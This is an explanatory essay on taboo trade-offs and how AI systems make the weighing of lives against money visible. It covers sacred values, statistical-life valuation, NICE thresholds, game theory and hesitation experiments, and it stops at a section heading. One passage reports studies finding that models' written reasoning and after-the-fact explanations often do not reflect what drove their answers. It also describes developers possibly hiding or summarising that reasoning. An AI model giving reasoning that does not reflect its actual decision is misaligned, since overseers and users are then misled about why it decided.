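# Taboo trade-offs and public reactions to AI systems that openly weigh lives against costs

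## What a taboo trade-off is and how AI systems make one visible

A taboo trade-off is a choice that sets something a community considers priceless, such as a child's life, against something ordinary, such as money. Psychologists usually study these trade-offs by describing a person who has to make one and asking people what they think of that person. The standard case comes from *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000). Robert, who directs health care management at a major hospital, can pay for a $1,000,000 liver transplant that five-year-old Johnny needs, or he can spend the money on other hospital needs, such as better equipment and salaries that attract talented doctors. Some participants read that he decided easily and quickly, others that he decided only after much time and thought, because observers react to how someone weighs such a choice as well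 as to what they choose.

Observers learn how a hospital director weighs lives against costs from what he says, or guess from how long he takes to decide. An AI system's weighing can be easier to examine. Its developer may publish the formula it follows, it may produce pages of text before answering, and researchers can give it the same dilemma thousands of times. This already matters in medicine. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) note in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* that large language models, the AI systems that read and write text, now help with diagnosis and treatment recommendations, and that a growing number of patients consult them directly.

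### Sacred values and the kinds of trade-off

Tetlock and colleagues define a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as having "infinite or transcendental significance", so that its members refuse to compare it with ordinary goods or exchange it for them. Sacred values can be secular, such as racial equality or individual autonomy, and they differ between groups. A value can count as sacred even when people's choices contradict what they say about it. For example, a community may declare that life has no price while its members make choices that imply one. Fiske and Tetlock (1997) point out in *Taboo Trade-offs* that most people are not willing to spend everything they own on their children's health and education.

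A routine trade-off sets one ordinary good against another, as when somebody pays a cleaner. A taboo trade-off sets a sacred value against an ordinary good, as Robert's choice does. A tragic trade-off sets two sacred values against each other. Tetlock and colleagues also wrote a tragic version of the hospital story, in which Johnny and an equally sick six-year-old boy both need the only liver and Robert can save just one of them.

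These labels describe how people see a choice, which researchers can test. Hanselmann and Tanner (2008), in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, asked 84 students in Zurich to consider several scenarios and rate how sacred each option was to them on a scale from 1 to 7. In one scenario, they imagined running a village that had suffered a severe flood and having to choose between flood protection and a facelift for the village square. The two options averaged 4.85 and 3.11 across the taboo scenarios, and 4.13 and 4.06 across the tragic ones, where similar ratings were expected. In the routine scenario, about a job offer, one option scored 3.92, higher than the researchers had expected. Sacredness is therefore a matter of degree, and respondents may not see a choice as routine even when researchers designed it to be.

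The border between taboo and tragic trade-offs is less sharp than the definitions suggest. Robert's $1,000,000 would have bought equipment and doctors, which presumably would have helped other patients. The choice looks taboo when only the budget is mentioned, but begins to look tragic when those patients are mentioned too. The distinction still matters because the theory predicts different reactions to the two, and it is easy to overlook when the subject is AI. A self-driving car that must hit one of two pedestrians faces a tragic trade-off, while an insurer's software that turns down a life-saving drug because of its cost faces a taboo one. Evidence about public anger at the insurer does not necessarily apply to the car.

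Fiske and Tetlock define a taboo trade-off as an *explicit* comparison or transaction that offends people's sense of what certain relationships are. Everybody who buys a car implicitly trades some safety for some money, and hardly anybody minds until somebody spells out the trade.

### What a "statistical life" costs

Governments explicitly weigh lives against costs. When officials decide how safe to make a road or how clean to make the air, their economists use a figure called the value of a statistical life.

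The arithmetic is short. In the EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation*, the US Environmental Protection Agency takes a group of 100,000 people and supposes that each would pay, on average, $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying over the next year. Across the group, that cut in risk means one expected death fewer:

100,000 people × 1/100,000 = 1 death prevented, on average

100,000 people × $100 = $10 million

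The value of a statistical life in this group is therefore $10 million. Dividing one person's payment by the risk it removes ($100 ÷ 0.00001) gives the same answer.

This figure reflects what each member of the group would pay for a small improvement in his or her own odds, when nobody knows whose death the money will prevent. It is not the price of a named person's life. If a woman would pay $100 to remove a tiny risk, we still don't know what she would pay to escape certain death, or what her town would pay to rescue her from a collapsed mine. The EPA says its own figure does not estimate what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. Johnny is a particular person, which is one reason the hospital story upsets people and a road-safety budget usually does not.

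Officials know that the term "value of a statistical life" invites misreading. "It's the value of reducing your risk of death by a little bit," says the economist Alan Krupnick in Resources for the Future's *Rethinking the Value of a Statistical Life*. The EPA has proposed replacing the term with "value of mortality risk reduction", because the old name suggests a mugger's demand for your money or your life. It would also change the unit to dollars per one-in-a-million chance of dying, so the $10 million in the example would become $10. Neither change would affect the underlying data or any decision based on them.

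The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently values a statistical life at $14.2 million, for analyses with 2025 as their base year. Analysts would therefore count a crash barrier that engineers expect to prevent two deaths as a $28.4 million benefit and compare that with the barrier's cost. An economist sees the figure as a record of people paying for slightly safer roads, but a reader who meets only the headline figure sees a government exchanging lives for dollars, which is a clear taboo trade-off.

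Health services often use a different unit, the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which equals one year in full health. Two years at half of full health also make one QALY, so officials can compare a treatment that lengthens life with one that makes it more bearable.

### Four ways in which an AI system's weighing becomes visible

People can learn how an AI system weighs lives from a published formula or set of weights, the system's explanation after a decision, its written-out reasoning, or preferences that researchers infer from many of its answers. These sources differ a lot in what they reveal and in how likely they are to reflect what determined the output.

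The clearest existing example doesn't involve AI. It is the published formula that the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) uses to advise the British health service on which treatments to fund. Since April 2026, NICE has normally regarded a treatment as good value if each extra quality-adjusted life year (QALY) costs no more than £25,000 to £35,000. It multiplies the QALYs gained by 1.2 for moderately severe conditions and by 1.7 for highly severe ones. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office, gives the example of an imaginary patient, Helen. Without treatment, she would live three years at 0.61 of full health, or 1.83 QALYs. With treatment, she would live five years at 0.97, or 4.85 QALYs. The gain is 3.02 QALYs, or 5.13 if her condition counts as highly severe. At the upper threshold, the treatment could cost about £106,000 in the first case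 and about £180,000 in the second.

If software ranked treatments by these numbers, anyone could see in advance how it trades money for health. Observers could read its rule, though they would have no hesitation to observe. They would still have to trust that the software follows the rule its owner has published. Language models have no comparable rule to read. Their behaviour depends on billions of numbers adjusted in training, and no one can point to the few that set the worth of a life. People have to rely on what the model writes or how it answers.

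A model asked to explain its choice will nearly always give a fluent reply. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) compares the reasons models give when they decide first with those they give when they reason first. A range of models faced 640 dilemmas based on a self-driving car whose brakes fail and which can spare only one of two parties. These are tragic trade-offs, which set life against life. Another model sorted the reasons into those about outcomes, such as saving the larger number, and those about duties and rights, such as treating everyone equally. On a scale from −1 (all duties) to +1 (all outcomes), the reasons averaged 0.230 when given after the decision and 0.052 when given before it.

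So a person who reads only the explanation a model gives after deciding may find it more calculating than a person who reads its reasoning beforehand. The comparison is imperfect because reasoning first also led models to save the larger group more often. But across models, the reasons given beforehand matched the choices much more closely than the reasons given afterwards, and Samway and colleagues suggest that models may give the later reasons because an explanation is expected.

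**Written-out reasoning.** Developers now train many models to produce a long text, usually called the chain of thought, while they work toward an answer. Some developers show users the full text, and others show an edited account called a reasoning summary. Of the ways to see an AI system weigh a decision, this is the most like watching Robert deliberate. A model may weigh the cost of a transplant against a child's life, go back and forth for several paragraphs and then recommend the transplant, with every step visible on the screen.

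Those steps may not have produced the recommendation. Researchers usually test this by planting a hint in a question, finding the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer, and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions. Depending on the model, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers, so someone who saw only the answers would have missed most of them. These rates depend heavily on the scoring method. In earlier work by Young, three methods applied to the same cases gave results as much as 12.9 percentage points apart.

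Other researchers have found much the same thing, so often that *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) calls the evidence of unfaithful reasoning extensive. But the evidence is mixed. According to the survey of earlier work in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer, yet their reasoning tends to be faithful when they need it to perform the task. Hint tests mostly use exam questions, so it is unclear how far their results hold for a model that weighs a life against a budget. Whether the reasoning is faithful may matter less for public reactions than one would think, because people respond to the weighing they read. A model could anger people by printing a cold comparison that had no effect on its recommendation, while another model that made the same comparison without writing it down would draw no anger.

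**Preferences inferred from many answers.** Researchers can also infer a model's preferences from the pattern in its choices, ignoring the reasons it writes. Hosseini and colleagues presented 12 language models with two patients who needed the same kidney, one of whom drank heavily, took drugs, smoked or ate badly. They tested some models both with and without extended reasoning, and ran ten separate sessions for each condition. When asked whether the patient was responsible for the behaviour, the models averaged 4.43 on a five-point scale, close to the 4.42 average of human participants in an earlier study. But most people gave the kidney to the patient who had not harmed their own health, while the models mostly chose to allocate it at random. Extended reasoning, if anything, strengthened this tendency.

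Researchers can use a model's choices to calculate an exchange rate, meaning the number of lives in one group that those choices imply are worth one life in another. The researchers in a sense construct this weighing, since the model may never have compared the groups in any text. The result also depends on the questions, which often force a choice between two options. Samway and colleagues warn that even trivial changes to a prompt can alter the answers.

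### Two questions

The story of Robert cannot show whether people react to a machine that weighs lives as they do to a person who does, because Robert is a man. Tetlock and colleagues asked participants whether he should lose his job and whether they would end the friendship if he were a friend. It is hard to say what would replace those judgments when software does the weighing. People might be angry at the developer or the hospital, or they might find nobody to blame. Hesitation is also hard to compare, because a model that writes four pages in ten seconds has deliberated at length if we count pages but barely paused if we count seconds.

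Fiske and Tetlock thought that public outrage over taboo trade-offs rewards human officials for hiding them. They judged secrecy to be the most viable defence for anyone whose job requires such trade-offs, followed by vague assurances, such as a workplace safety agency's claim that it would never put a price on life. They expected that reasoning openly and carefully about the trade-off would probably be the least effective strategy politically. An AI developer who took the same view could keep the formula private, train the model to give bland explanations, replace the reasoning with a summary, or make large-scale testing difficult. Developers can have other motives for each of these, such as protecting trade secrets, so concealment alone would not show that fear of outrage had caused it.

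## Theories of why weighing a life against money offends

Observers judge a hospital director partly by what he considered, even when they approve of what he did. An economist would find that strange, because a director who compares a child's transplant with new equipment, and then pays for the transplant, has harmed nobody and has made the kind of comparison that a budget requires. Psychologists, game theorists and legal scholars have each tried to explain why people object. Their explanations agree about the director but differ when software makes the comparison.

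### Protecting sacred values

Tetlock and colleagues object to two pictures of the mind that were common in psychology, which treat people as amateur scientists looking for causes or amateur economists looking for the best deal. In both, flexibility is a virtue. They add the "intuitive moralist-theologian", who tries to keep certain values safe from money and free-ranging inquiry. For such a person, refusing even to think about a proposal can be the right thing to do.

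The theory, called the sacred-value-protection model, describes two ways people respond to a threat. One is moral outrage, which combines harsh judgments of someone's character, anger or disgust, and a wish to punish. Outrage can also extend to bystanders. If Robert's colleague hears about his hesitation and shrugs, the theory predicts that people will want to punish the colleague too, for failing to help condemn Robert.

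The other response is moral cleansing, in which people who feel tainted do something to reaffirm the threatened value, such as offering to help a campaign for organ donation. They may do this after only reading about the trade. Most older theories of guilt and inconsistency required people to have acted against their own beliefs, but Tetlock and colleagues think that briefly having a forbidden thought is enough, even if the person then rejects it. They draw on the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's idea that people briefly accept any proposition when they first encounter it, which would mean that everyone who understands the trade has momentarily entertained it.

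The theory's most distinctive prediction is that the longer a decision-maker seems to have considered trading a life for money, the angrier observers will be, even if he saves the life. But if he must choose between lives, long deliberation should make him look wise, because it shows respect for the life he is about to lose.

Tetlock and colleagues also think people express outrage partly to convince themselves of their own decency and partly to uphold a shared norm, so they should express more of it when others who share the norm are watching. The researchers offered this as an untested hypothesis.

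The theory describes what people do when something threatens a sacred value, but it did not originally explain which values are sacred. Identifying sacred values by the anger that threats to them provoke, and then explaining the anger by the sacredness, is circular. Tetlock and colleagues try to avoid this problem by drawing on the anthropologist Alan Fiske's work on the different kinds of relationship that people have with one another.

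### "To compare is to destroy"

To explain why thinking for longer would make things worse, Tetlock and colleagues draw on the philosopher Joseph Raz's argument about values that cannot be measured on the same scale. In the sense used by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, two things are incommensurable if neither is better and they are not equally good. Raz's example is a choice between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better, but they do not seem equal either, because a slightly improved legal career would still not clearly be better than the musical one.

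That kind of incommensurability makes a choice hard but not offensive. People would sympathise with a friend who agonised over choosing between law and the clarinet. So Raz needs a stronger concept for friendship and money, constitutive incommensurability, in which comparing the two undermines one of them. Tetlock and colleagues summarise the idea as "To compare is to destroy." On this view, a man who works out what his marriage is worth in salary has already stopped being fully a husband.

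In *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, the philosopher Chang (2001) reconstructs and then attacks Raz's argument that friends must believe friendship and money cannot be compared. Suppose a billionaire offers you a million dollars to end a friendship. Most people would refuse, and would resent the suggestion that they might accept. Raz thinks social convention makes this refusal and resentment part of what friendship is. Because they express a high regard for the friend, he argues, some belief about friendship and money must lie behind them. It can't be that friendship is worth less than money, or the same. Raz also rejects the belief that friendship is worth more, because people who thought so should be happy to buy friends, and they aren't. The remaining belief is that the two cannot be compared at all.

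Raz adds a distinction between direct and indirect exchanges. People condemn somebody who takes cash to stop seeing a friend, but they readily forgive somebody who moves away for a better-paid job. The friend loses about as much in both cases, but only the cash makes the exchange direct. Chang extends the point to danger. Most people would refuse a lump sum to breathe in a known carcinogen, though many accept a higher wage for a job that exposes them to one. This is consistent with the unease about the value of a statistical life, which takes the indirect trades people make in their jobs and purchases and states them as if they were direct.

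Chang raises strong objections to the argument. If I judge that my friendship with Eve is worth more than a dollar, I have compared the two, and it would be absurd to say that this makes me incapable of being her friend. Incomparability is also symmetrical. If friendship cannot be compared with money, then money cannot be compared with friendship, so it is hard to see how believing this could express special regard for friends. Chang suspects that people who call a friend "incomparable" mean *incomparably better*, as one might say of a great pianist, which is itself an emphatic comparison. People also accept some direct exchanges. Chang would happily give up a toaster oven to save a human life, and so would nearly everybody.

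These objections weaken Raz's thesis more than the psychology, because Tetlock and colleagues need only claim that people *treat* the comparison as corrupting. But the toaster example suggests that their slogan is too broad. Someone who immediately says that a child matters more than a million dollars has ranked the two and will probably be praised for it. People are offended by the suggestion that the money might matter more, which a week of deliberation carries but a quick answer in the child's favour doesn't.

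### Prices in the wrong relationship

Fiske and Tetlock explain the offence in terms of relationships. In Fiske's theory, people everywhere organise their dealings with one another using four basic models, each of which allows a different kind of comparison.

| Model | How it works | What people can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Communal sharing | Members of a family or community treat what they have as common | Only who belongs and who doesn't |
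| Authority ranking | Subordinates defer to superiors, who owe them protection | Who comes before whom |
| Equality matching | People take turns and return favours in kind | How many turns or favours somebody owes |
| Market pricing | People deal by prices, wages, rents and cost-benefit ratios | Any mixture of goods, by ratio |

The same dinner can fall under any of the four models. You pay for it at a restaurant, cook one in return if a colleague made it, and hug your mother for it. Asking your mother for the bill would hurt her because it would imply that you saw the relationship as commercial. On this account, a taboo trade-off applies market pricing where people think another model should govern. Caring for a sick child belongs to communal sharing, which doesn't use ratios, so a director who divides the child's prospects by the cost has misunderstood what a hospital owes the child.

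This adds some of the content that the theory of sacred values lacked, and it makes finer predictions. Fiske and Tetlock think that people in most cultures rank the four models in the order of the table, with communal sharing at the top. Moving something down one step usually seems odd or improper. Moving it down three steps, from communal sharing to market pricing, is the worst breach, which is why charging your child for nursing is monstrous. Moving something up offends less, and giving a customer something for nothing may even seem kind.

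The boundaries differ between societies and change over time. In the American Civil War, a wealthy man could legally pay somebody to serve in the army in his place, which later generations saw as wrong. The Moose people of Burkina Faso, shocked by how many things their French colonisers put a price on, had a myth that French parents kept accounts and handed their grown children an itemised bill for their upbringing. People also disagree within one society. Tetlock and colleagues found that proposals to buy and sell votes or body parts angered conservatives, liberals and socialists but barely annoyed libertarian students.

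The theory also covers situations that no custom has settled. Fiske and Tetlock expect people to argue about these by analogy, with each side likening the new thing to something familiar. They list new technology among the causes of such arguments. An insurer might present its software as a kind of accountant, for whom using ratios is proper, while a patient might see it as a kind of nurse. The theory doesn't specify which analogy will win, which limits its use for prediction.

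### How absolutely people hold these values

Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca studied individual decisions, and their *Protected Values* (1997) describes values that people say they would not trade for anything else, especially money. These overlap heavily with Tetlock's sacred values, and Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues treat the work on both as one line of research. But a person can hold a protected value alone, whereas a sacred value belongs to a moral community. For example, a man who refuses at any price to let developers cut down an ancient tree has a protected value even if his neighbours think he is being unreasonable.

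Baron and Spranca also expected people with protected values to care little about quantity. If destroying a species is forbidden, then destroying one can seem as bad as destroying a hundred. They expected these people to care as well about their own part in the harm, not only about the harm itself. Both features make protected values hard to fit into a cost-benefit analysis, where a bigger loss has to count for more.

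Hardly anybody lives as if life were priceless. Ordinary car buyers, for example, accept less safety to save money. People who call life priceless must therefore mean something weaker. Perhaps they mean that nobody should openly put a price on it, or perhaps they have not thought about small risks at all.

Tetlock (2003) reports in *Thinking the unthinkable* that people who condemn a taboo trade-off often go along with it once somebody describes the same choice as routine or tragic. Tetlock and colleagues had already conceded that the word "taboo" is misleading if it suggests automatic, unreasoning horror. In earlier work, Tetlock had found that people soften their opposition to organ sales if convinced that the sales would save lives and that the poor would get help buying organs and would not have to sell their own.

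The anger can still be sincere. People can allow exceptions to a rule and still apply it in most cases, and a politician who breaks it can face real anger even if voters might have accepted the same decision had it been described better. But this flexibility is a reason not to take survey answers such as "no amount of money" literally. It also leaves open why people who don't hold these values absolutely punish others for failing to act as if they did.

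### The advantage of not looking

Game theory offers an explanation that doesn't require anything to be sacred. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without looking*, start from an observation about colleagues. We warm to a colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper, and we are wary of one who first asks how many pages it has. The second colleague may well say yes, but the question shows that the answer depends on how much work is involved, so we expect them to refuse when the paper is too long.

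They model this as a repeated game between two players, Anna and Ben. In each round, Anna receives a sealed envelope stating how much she would gain by letting Ben down this time, which is usually a little but occasionally a lot. She chooses whether to open it, then either cooperates or defects. Ben sees both whether she looked and what she did. He can then walk away or stay, and if he stays, there is a fixed chance of another round.

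Suppose Anna gains 1 each round she cooperates, and the chance of another round, while Ben stays, is 0.8. If she always cooperates, the relationship is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5 to her. The envelope contains 2 with probability 0.7 and 10 with probability 0.3, so defecting once without looking would gain her 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 4.4 on average. Ben gains 1 whenever she cooperates and loses 3 whenever she defects.

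These numbers meet the two conditions that Hoffman and colleagues set. The small temptation must be more common than the large one, as it is here. Ben must also lose on average with a partner who cooperates only when the temptation is small, and here he loses 0.2 per round (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2). If he lost only 2 from each betrayal, he would come out slightly ahead and could put up with her. The table gives Anna's expected totals, then Ben's.

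| Anna's strategy | Ben leaves if she looks | Ben leaves only if she defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates without looking | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| Looks, then always cooperates | 1, 1 | 5, 5 |
| Looks, cooperates only when the envelope holds 2 | 3.7, −0.2 | 8.4, −0.5 |
| Always defects | 4.4, −3 | 4.4, −3 |

If Ben leaves whenever Anna looks, she can do no better than to keep the envelope shut and cooperate, which earns her 5. If he tolerates looking, her best plan is to check every envelope and betray him when she finds a 10, which earns her 8.4 and leaves him with a loss. Refusing to tolerate looking therefore protects Ben over the whole relationship, even though it seems petty in any single round where Anna looks and still cooperates, since she has done him no harm.

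The result depends on the size of the temptation. Anna will cooperate without looking as long as the relationship is worth at least the *average* temptation, 4.4. Ben is safe with a partner who looks only if it is worth at least the *largest* temptation, 10. Here it is worth 5, so it matters whether Anna looks. If the chance of another round rose to 0.9, the relationship would be worth 10, and Ben could let Anna look because she would resist even the largest temptation. If the chance fell below about 0.77, she would do better to defect at once. So the theory predicts offence where temptations are large but rare and betrayal does serious harm. Selling a child or betraying a country seems to fit, but Hoffman and colleagues admit that nobody has shown that taboo trade-offs in general have these features.

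People don't work through such tables before getting angry, and the theory doesn't assume they do. Hoffman and colleagues simulated populations in which successful strategies spread by imitation or reproduction, starting from thousands of random mixtures. The populations settled into one of three patterns: everybody defected and nobody stayed, partners tolerated looking, or people cooperated without looking and enough of their partners punished looking to deter it. A gut feeling that looking is wrong could spread in the same way without anyone knowing what it is for.

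One difficulty in applying the game to Robert is that a family may deal with a transplant director only once. *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) partly addresses this with a model without repetition, in which people who ignore the payoffs still become more attractive partners because they show that a high temptation won't sway them.

The other, more serious difficulty is that the envelope contains a cost to Anna herself, while Robert isn't spending his own money. Hoffman and colleagues stress this distinction, arguing that voters want a president to count likely deaths before invading a country and object only if he considers the effect on his own votes. The game explains anger at Robert if observers see him as the hospital's agent, protecting its budget at Johnny's expense. It explains much less if they see him as a trustee choosing between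 one patient and many others.

Hoffman and colleagues conclude that people who call for a ban on a taboo trade gain trust by showing that they would never consider the trade, while everyone else bears the burden of the ban. If that is right, a society could have more such bans than are good for it, and their supporters' sincerity would not be evidence against this.

### How societies ration without seeming to

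The theories so far concern a person watching a single decision. In *Tragic Choices* (1978), the American legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt asked how a society copes with such decisions year after year. They separate first-order decisions, about how much of a scarce good to supply, from second-order decisions, about who gets it. If 800 people need dialysis, a government makes a first-order decision when it pays for 500 places. Choosing the 500 patients is a second-order decision.

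Calabresi and Bobbitt call both kinds of decision "tragic", but in the terms used here the first-order decision is a taboo trade-off and only the second-order one is tragic. The two are connected, because paying for 800 places would remove the need to choose among patients, and any painful choice among them reminds people that somebody decided to stop at 500.

A society can leave the choice of who lives to a market, a political body, a lottery or custom, and Calabresi and Bobbitt find fault with all of them. In a market, the rich can outbid the poor for the means to survive, and everyone can see the price put on a life. Giving everyone the same spending power would remove the advantage of the rich, but the price would still be visible. An accountable public body can be fairer, but it has to give reasons, which means saying publicly that some people have a better claim to live. A lottery avoids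 this by ignoring differences that most people think matter, such as who would benefit most. Custom hides the fact that a choice is being made, but only until people notice whom it favours.

Societies therefore mix the methods and move between them. According to Kirkus Reviews, the book concludes that cyclical patterns are the most common. Each method honours some values at the expense of others, and this neglect causes growing discontent until people demand a change. On this view, a reform that ends one scandal usually leads to another, because the new method neglects other values. But changing the method keeps any one value from being neglected permanently.

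Deception can help a method of making life-and-death decisions last longer. Doctors may say that a patient is medically unsuitable for dialysis when the real reason is a shortage of machines. A jury can decide a terrible case without giving reasons, so it never has to state a general rule about whose life counts for more. Calabresi and Bobbitt saw value in such arrangements because they let a community keep declaring that life is beyond price. But they also saw a drawback in the dishonesty, which prevents people from challenging choices they do not know anyone made.

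Fiske and Tetlock build on Calabresi's work and add a political mechanism. Opposition parties benefit from exposing a government's taboo trade-offs, but a party that expects to govern soon will face the same trade-offs. Rival parties may therefore quietly agree to leave these decisions to agencies, courts and commissions that voters rarely notice.

Fiske and Tetlock describe an experiment in which Tetlock and Richard Boettger asked people to play drug regulators deciding whether to admit a drug that would save 300, 600 or 900 lives. In some versions, its side effects would also kill 100 or 300 people. When participants knew they would have to answer publicly for admitting a drug that killed some and saved more, many wanted to put off the decision for the maximum of a year, even though the researchers had told them there was almost no chance of a safer drug appearing by then. They also eagerly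 passed the decision to another agency when they could. The dilemma weighed lives against other lives, not money, so the strong urge to delay or hand over a decision is not unique to taboo trade-offs.

### What follows for a machine that always calculates

Hypothetical software that advises a hospital on transplants must estimate the patient's chances, look up the cost and compare the two before every recommendation. It shows the comparison on the screen. These theories are all about people, so applying them to the software takes some extrapolation.

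The sacred-value-protection model implies that the software offends in every case, even when it recommends the transplant, and that longer visible comparisons offend more. The model is less clear about whom people would be angry at. Raz's argument is about people who disqualify themselves as friends or parents, and software may never have held such a role. But the model also predicts that people will punish those who tolerate forbidden thinking, and the hospital that bought the software is an obvious target.

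On Fiske's account, people's reactions depend heavily on what they take the software to be. If they see it as an accounting tool, its ratios should cause little anger, because ratios are expected in accounting. If it chats warmly with patients about their fears, people may come to see it as something closer to a nurse, and the same ratios should shock them. Fiske's account also suggests that a tragic trade-off, which sets life against life, could offend for some of the same reasons as a taboo one, which sets life against money. Market pricing is about ratios, and money is only its most familiar form. Software that treats one young patient as worth 1.7 old ones applies the arithmetic of the market to lives, which could offend people who would accept a doctor's anguished choice between the same patients.

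In the envelope game, trust depends on what the weighing reveals about future behaviour. Software that calculates every time is like a player who opens every envelope, so patients should distrust it if they think a large enough saving for the hospital would change its advice. They should mind much less if it weighs only costs to them, such as pain or the risks of surgery. The game also assumes that nobody can look while appearing not to, which may not hold for software. People give themselves away by pausing or asking questions, but a developer can leave the comparison off the screen. Once patients know this, they should trust software that hides the comparison no more than software that shows it.

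However, testers can present software with thousands of large temptations and record what it does, which they can't do with Anna. If it recommends the transplant every time, however much money is at stake, then Ben's reason for leaving no longer applies, and patients who understood the tests should stop minding that it looks at the money. The sacred-value-protection model implies that they would still mind, because considering the trade is itself the offence. Baron and Spranca's work suggests that reactions would vary, and that people who hold a protected value against pricing lives would object whatever the tests showed.

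Calabresi and Bobbitt's theory focuses on the institution using the software. A hospital that openly applies a fixed formula is in the position of an accountable public body that has to decide whose claim is stronger, and unlike a jury, it does not disband afterward. The theory implies that critics will attack whichever value the formula neglects, and that they will find another after each revision. It also suggests why a hospital might want such software. If the formula is secret or too complicated to follow, managers can say that the computer decided, and the software then hides the choice it seemed to expose.

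## Experiments on people who hesitate between a life and money

In 2000, Tetlock and colleagues tested the sacred-value-protection model's prediction about hesitation by varying how long Robert deliberates and asking readers to judge him. Later experiments support part of their findings and contradict another part.

The researchers first tested whether taboo trades offend people at all. They recruited 127 students from campus political groups and asked them to judge five routine trades, such as paying somebody to clean a house, and nine taboo ones, such as buying votes, body parts or the right to adopt an orphan. Outrage averaged 4.48 on a 7-point scale for the taboo trades and 2.68 for the routine ones. The 12 libertarians were the only group that hardly minded the taboo trades, and their written comments suggest that they reserved their anger for people who want to ban such deals. The socialists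 disliked even the routine trades more than the other groups did.

Just reading the list seems to have affected the mainstream students. Liberals and conservatives were more willing to campaign against a fictional proposal to legalise the sale of adoption rights if they had read about the taboo trades first (5.68 against 4.35 for liberals and 5.46 against 4.48 for conservatives, on a 7-point scale). But none of these trades involved anyone hesitating, and few put a life at stake.

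### Robert's hesitation

In the second experiment, 228 people each read one of eight versions of Robert's story. Robert faced either the taboo choice, between saving Johnny and meeting the hospital's other needs, or the tragic one, between saving Johnny and saving another sick boy. He either found the decision easy and made it quickly, or found it very difficult and needed "much time, thought, and contemplation". Then he either saved Johnny or didn't.

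The researchers combined the answers into two scores, both from 1 to 7. The outrage score measures how participants saw the decision, including how bad, foolish, immoral, unfair and disgusting it seemed. The punishment score measures whether they thought Robert deserved punishment and should lose his job, and whether they would end a friendship with him.

| Robert's choice | Outrage if quick and easy | Outrage if slow and difficult | Punishment if quick and easy | Punishment if slow and difficult |
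|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo: saves Johnny | 1.51 | 3.43 | 1.66 | 3.13 |
| Taboo: spends the money on the hospital | 5.14 | 5.71 | 3.35 | 4.13 |
| Tragic: saves Johnny | 4.43 | 3.05 | 3.29 | 1.92 |
| Tragic: saves the other boy | 4.31 | 3.33 | 3.37 | 2.24 |

As the theory predicts, a difficult decision drew more outrage than an easy one across the taboo versions (4.48 versus 3.23) but less across the tragic versions (3.18 versus 4.37).

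The taboo average combines two very different results. Hesitating raised the outrage score by almost two points when Robert saved Johnny, but by only about half a point when he let Johnny die. The smaller increase was not statistically significant, although participants did want to punish Robert more for hesitating in that case. Most of the evidence that hesitation causes outrage therefore comes from the versions in which Robert does the right thing.

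Participants on average still leaned towards approving of the slow Robert who saved Johnny. His decision scored 3.43, below the midpoint of the scale, so "outrage" is a strong word even in this case. Hesitating over the money lost him much of the credit he would otherwise have earned, but participants were more upset with a Robert who quickly picked one dying boy over another.

Participants also said how willing they were to help a campaign for organ donation. Willingness averaged 5.33 after a slow taboo decision and 4.46 after a quick one. When the decision was slow, willingness was about as high when Robert saved Johnny as when he didn't. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that readers felt it had been a close call and that the next child might not be so lucky, though they offered this explanation only after seeing the results. They also acknowledge a more practical explanation, that the story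 made people think hospitals needed more help with desperately ill patients.

The experiment's wording is a weakness because a single sentence tells readers that Robert took a long time, found the decision hard and thought about it a lot. Readers who disliked the slow Robert might have objected to any of these. They don't always go together, since a director may take three weeks because his committee meets once a month, or agonise over a decision and still make it the same day.

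### What a quick decision signals

Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro (2012), in *How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character*, propose that observers care how torn a person was and infer this from how long the decision took. They compare a decision to a tug-of-war between good and bad motives, which ends quickly if one side is much stronger and slowly if the sides are evenly matched. A quick decision therefore suggests that the person is thoroughly good or thoroughly bad, depending on what they decide, while a slow one suggests mixed motives.

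In their first experiment, 119 people read about Justin and Nate, who each found a wallet full of cash in a car park. Justin decided quickly what to do, while Nate decided after long, careful thought. Participants thought Justin had better character than Nate when both men handed in the wallet, and worse character when both kept the cash. They also saw Justin as much more certain of his decision (6.17 against 2.33 on a 7-point scale). Once the researchers controlled for how certain each man seemed, speed made no further difference to how participants judged them.

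The wallet story still mixes decision time with careful thought, so the second experiment told 553 students how long a character took to decide and nothing else about how she decided. Pamela, who struggles to support two children, works for a rich bachelor whose interest in her son Alan makes her uneasy. He offers to triple her salary if she lets him adopt the boy. Pamela takes either 3 seconds or 3 days to answer. This is a taboo trade-off between money and a child's safety and place in his family, although his life is not directly at stake.

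When Pamela accepted, students judged her more harshly if she had taken 3 seconds rather than three days. When she refused, they judged her slightly better for answering in 3 seconds, but this result was weak, because a gap at least that large would appear about 9% of the time if speed made no difference. Students also rated her wish to protect her children 3.89 points above her wish for money if she refused at once, and 2.78 points above it if she took three days. Even when she had spent three days thinking about a price for her son, they still believed that she mainly wanted to protect him.

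These results fit the tug-of-war idea but don't prove it. The researchers varied speed but only measured certainty and motives, so students who already liked Pamela may have credited her with better motives. A stronger test would vary time and inner conflict separately, for example by having Pamela know her answer immediately but be unable to reach her employer for three days.

### Repeating the hospital experiment

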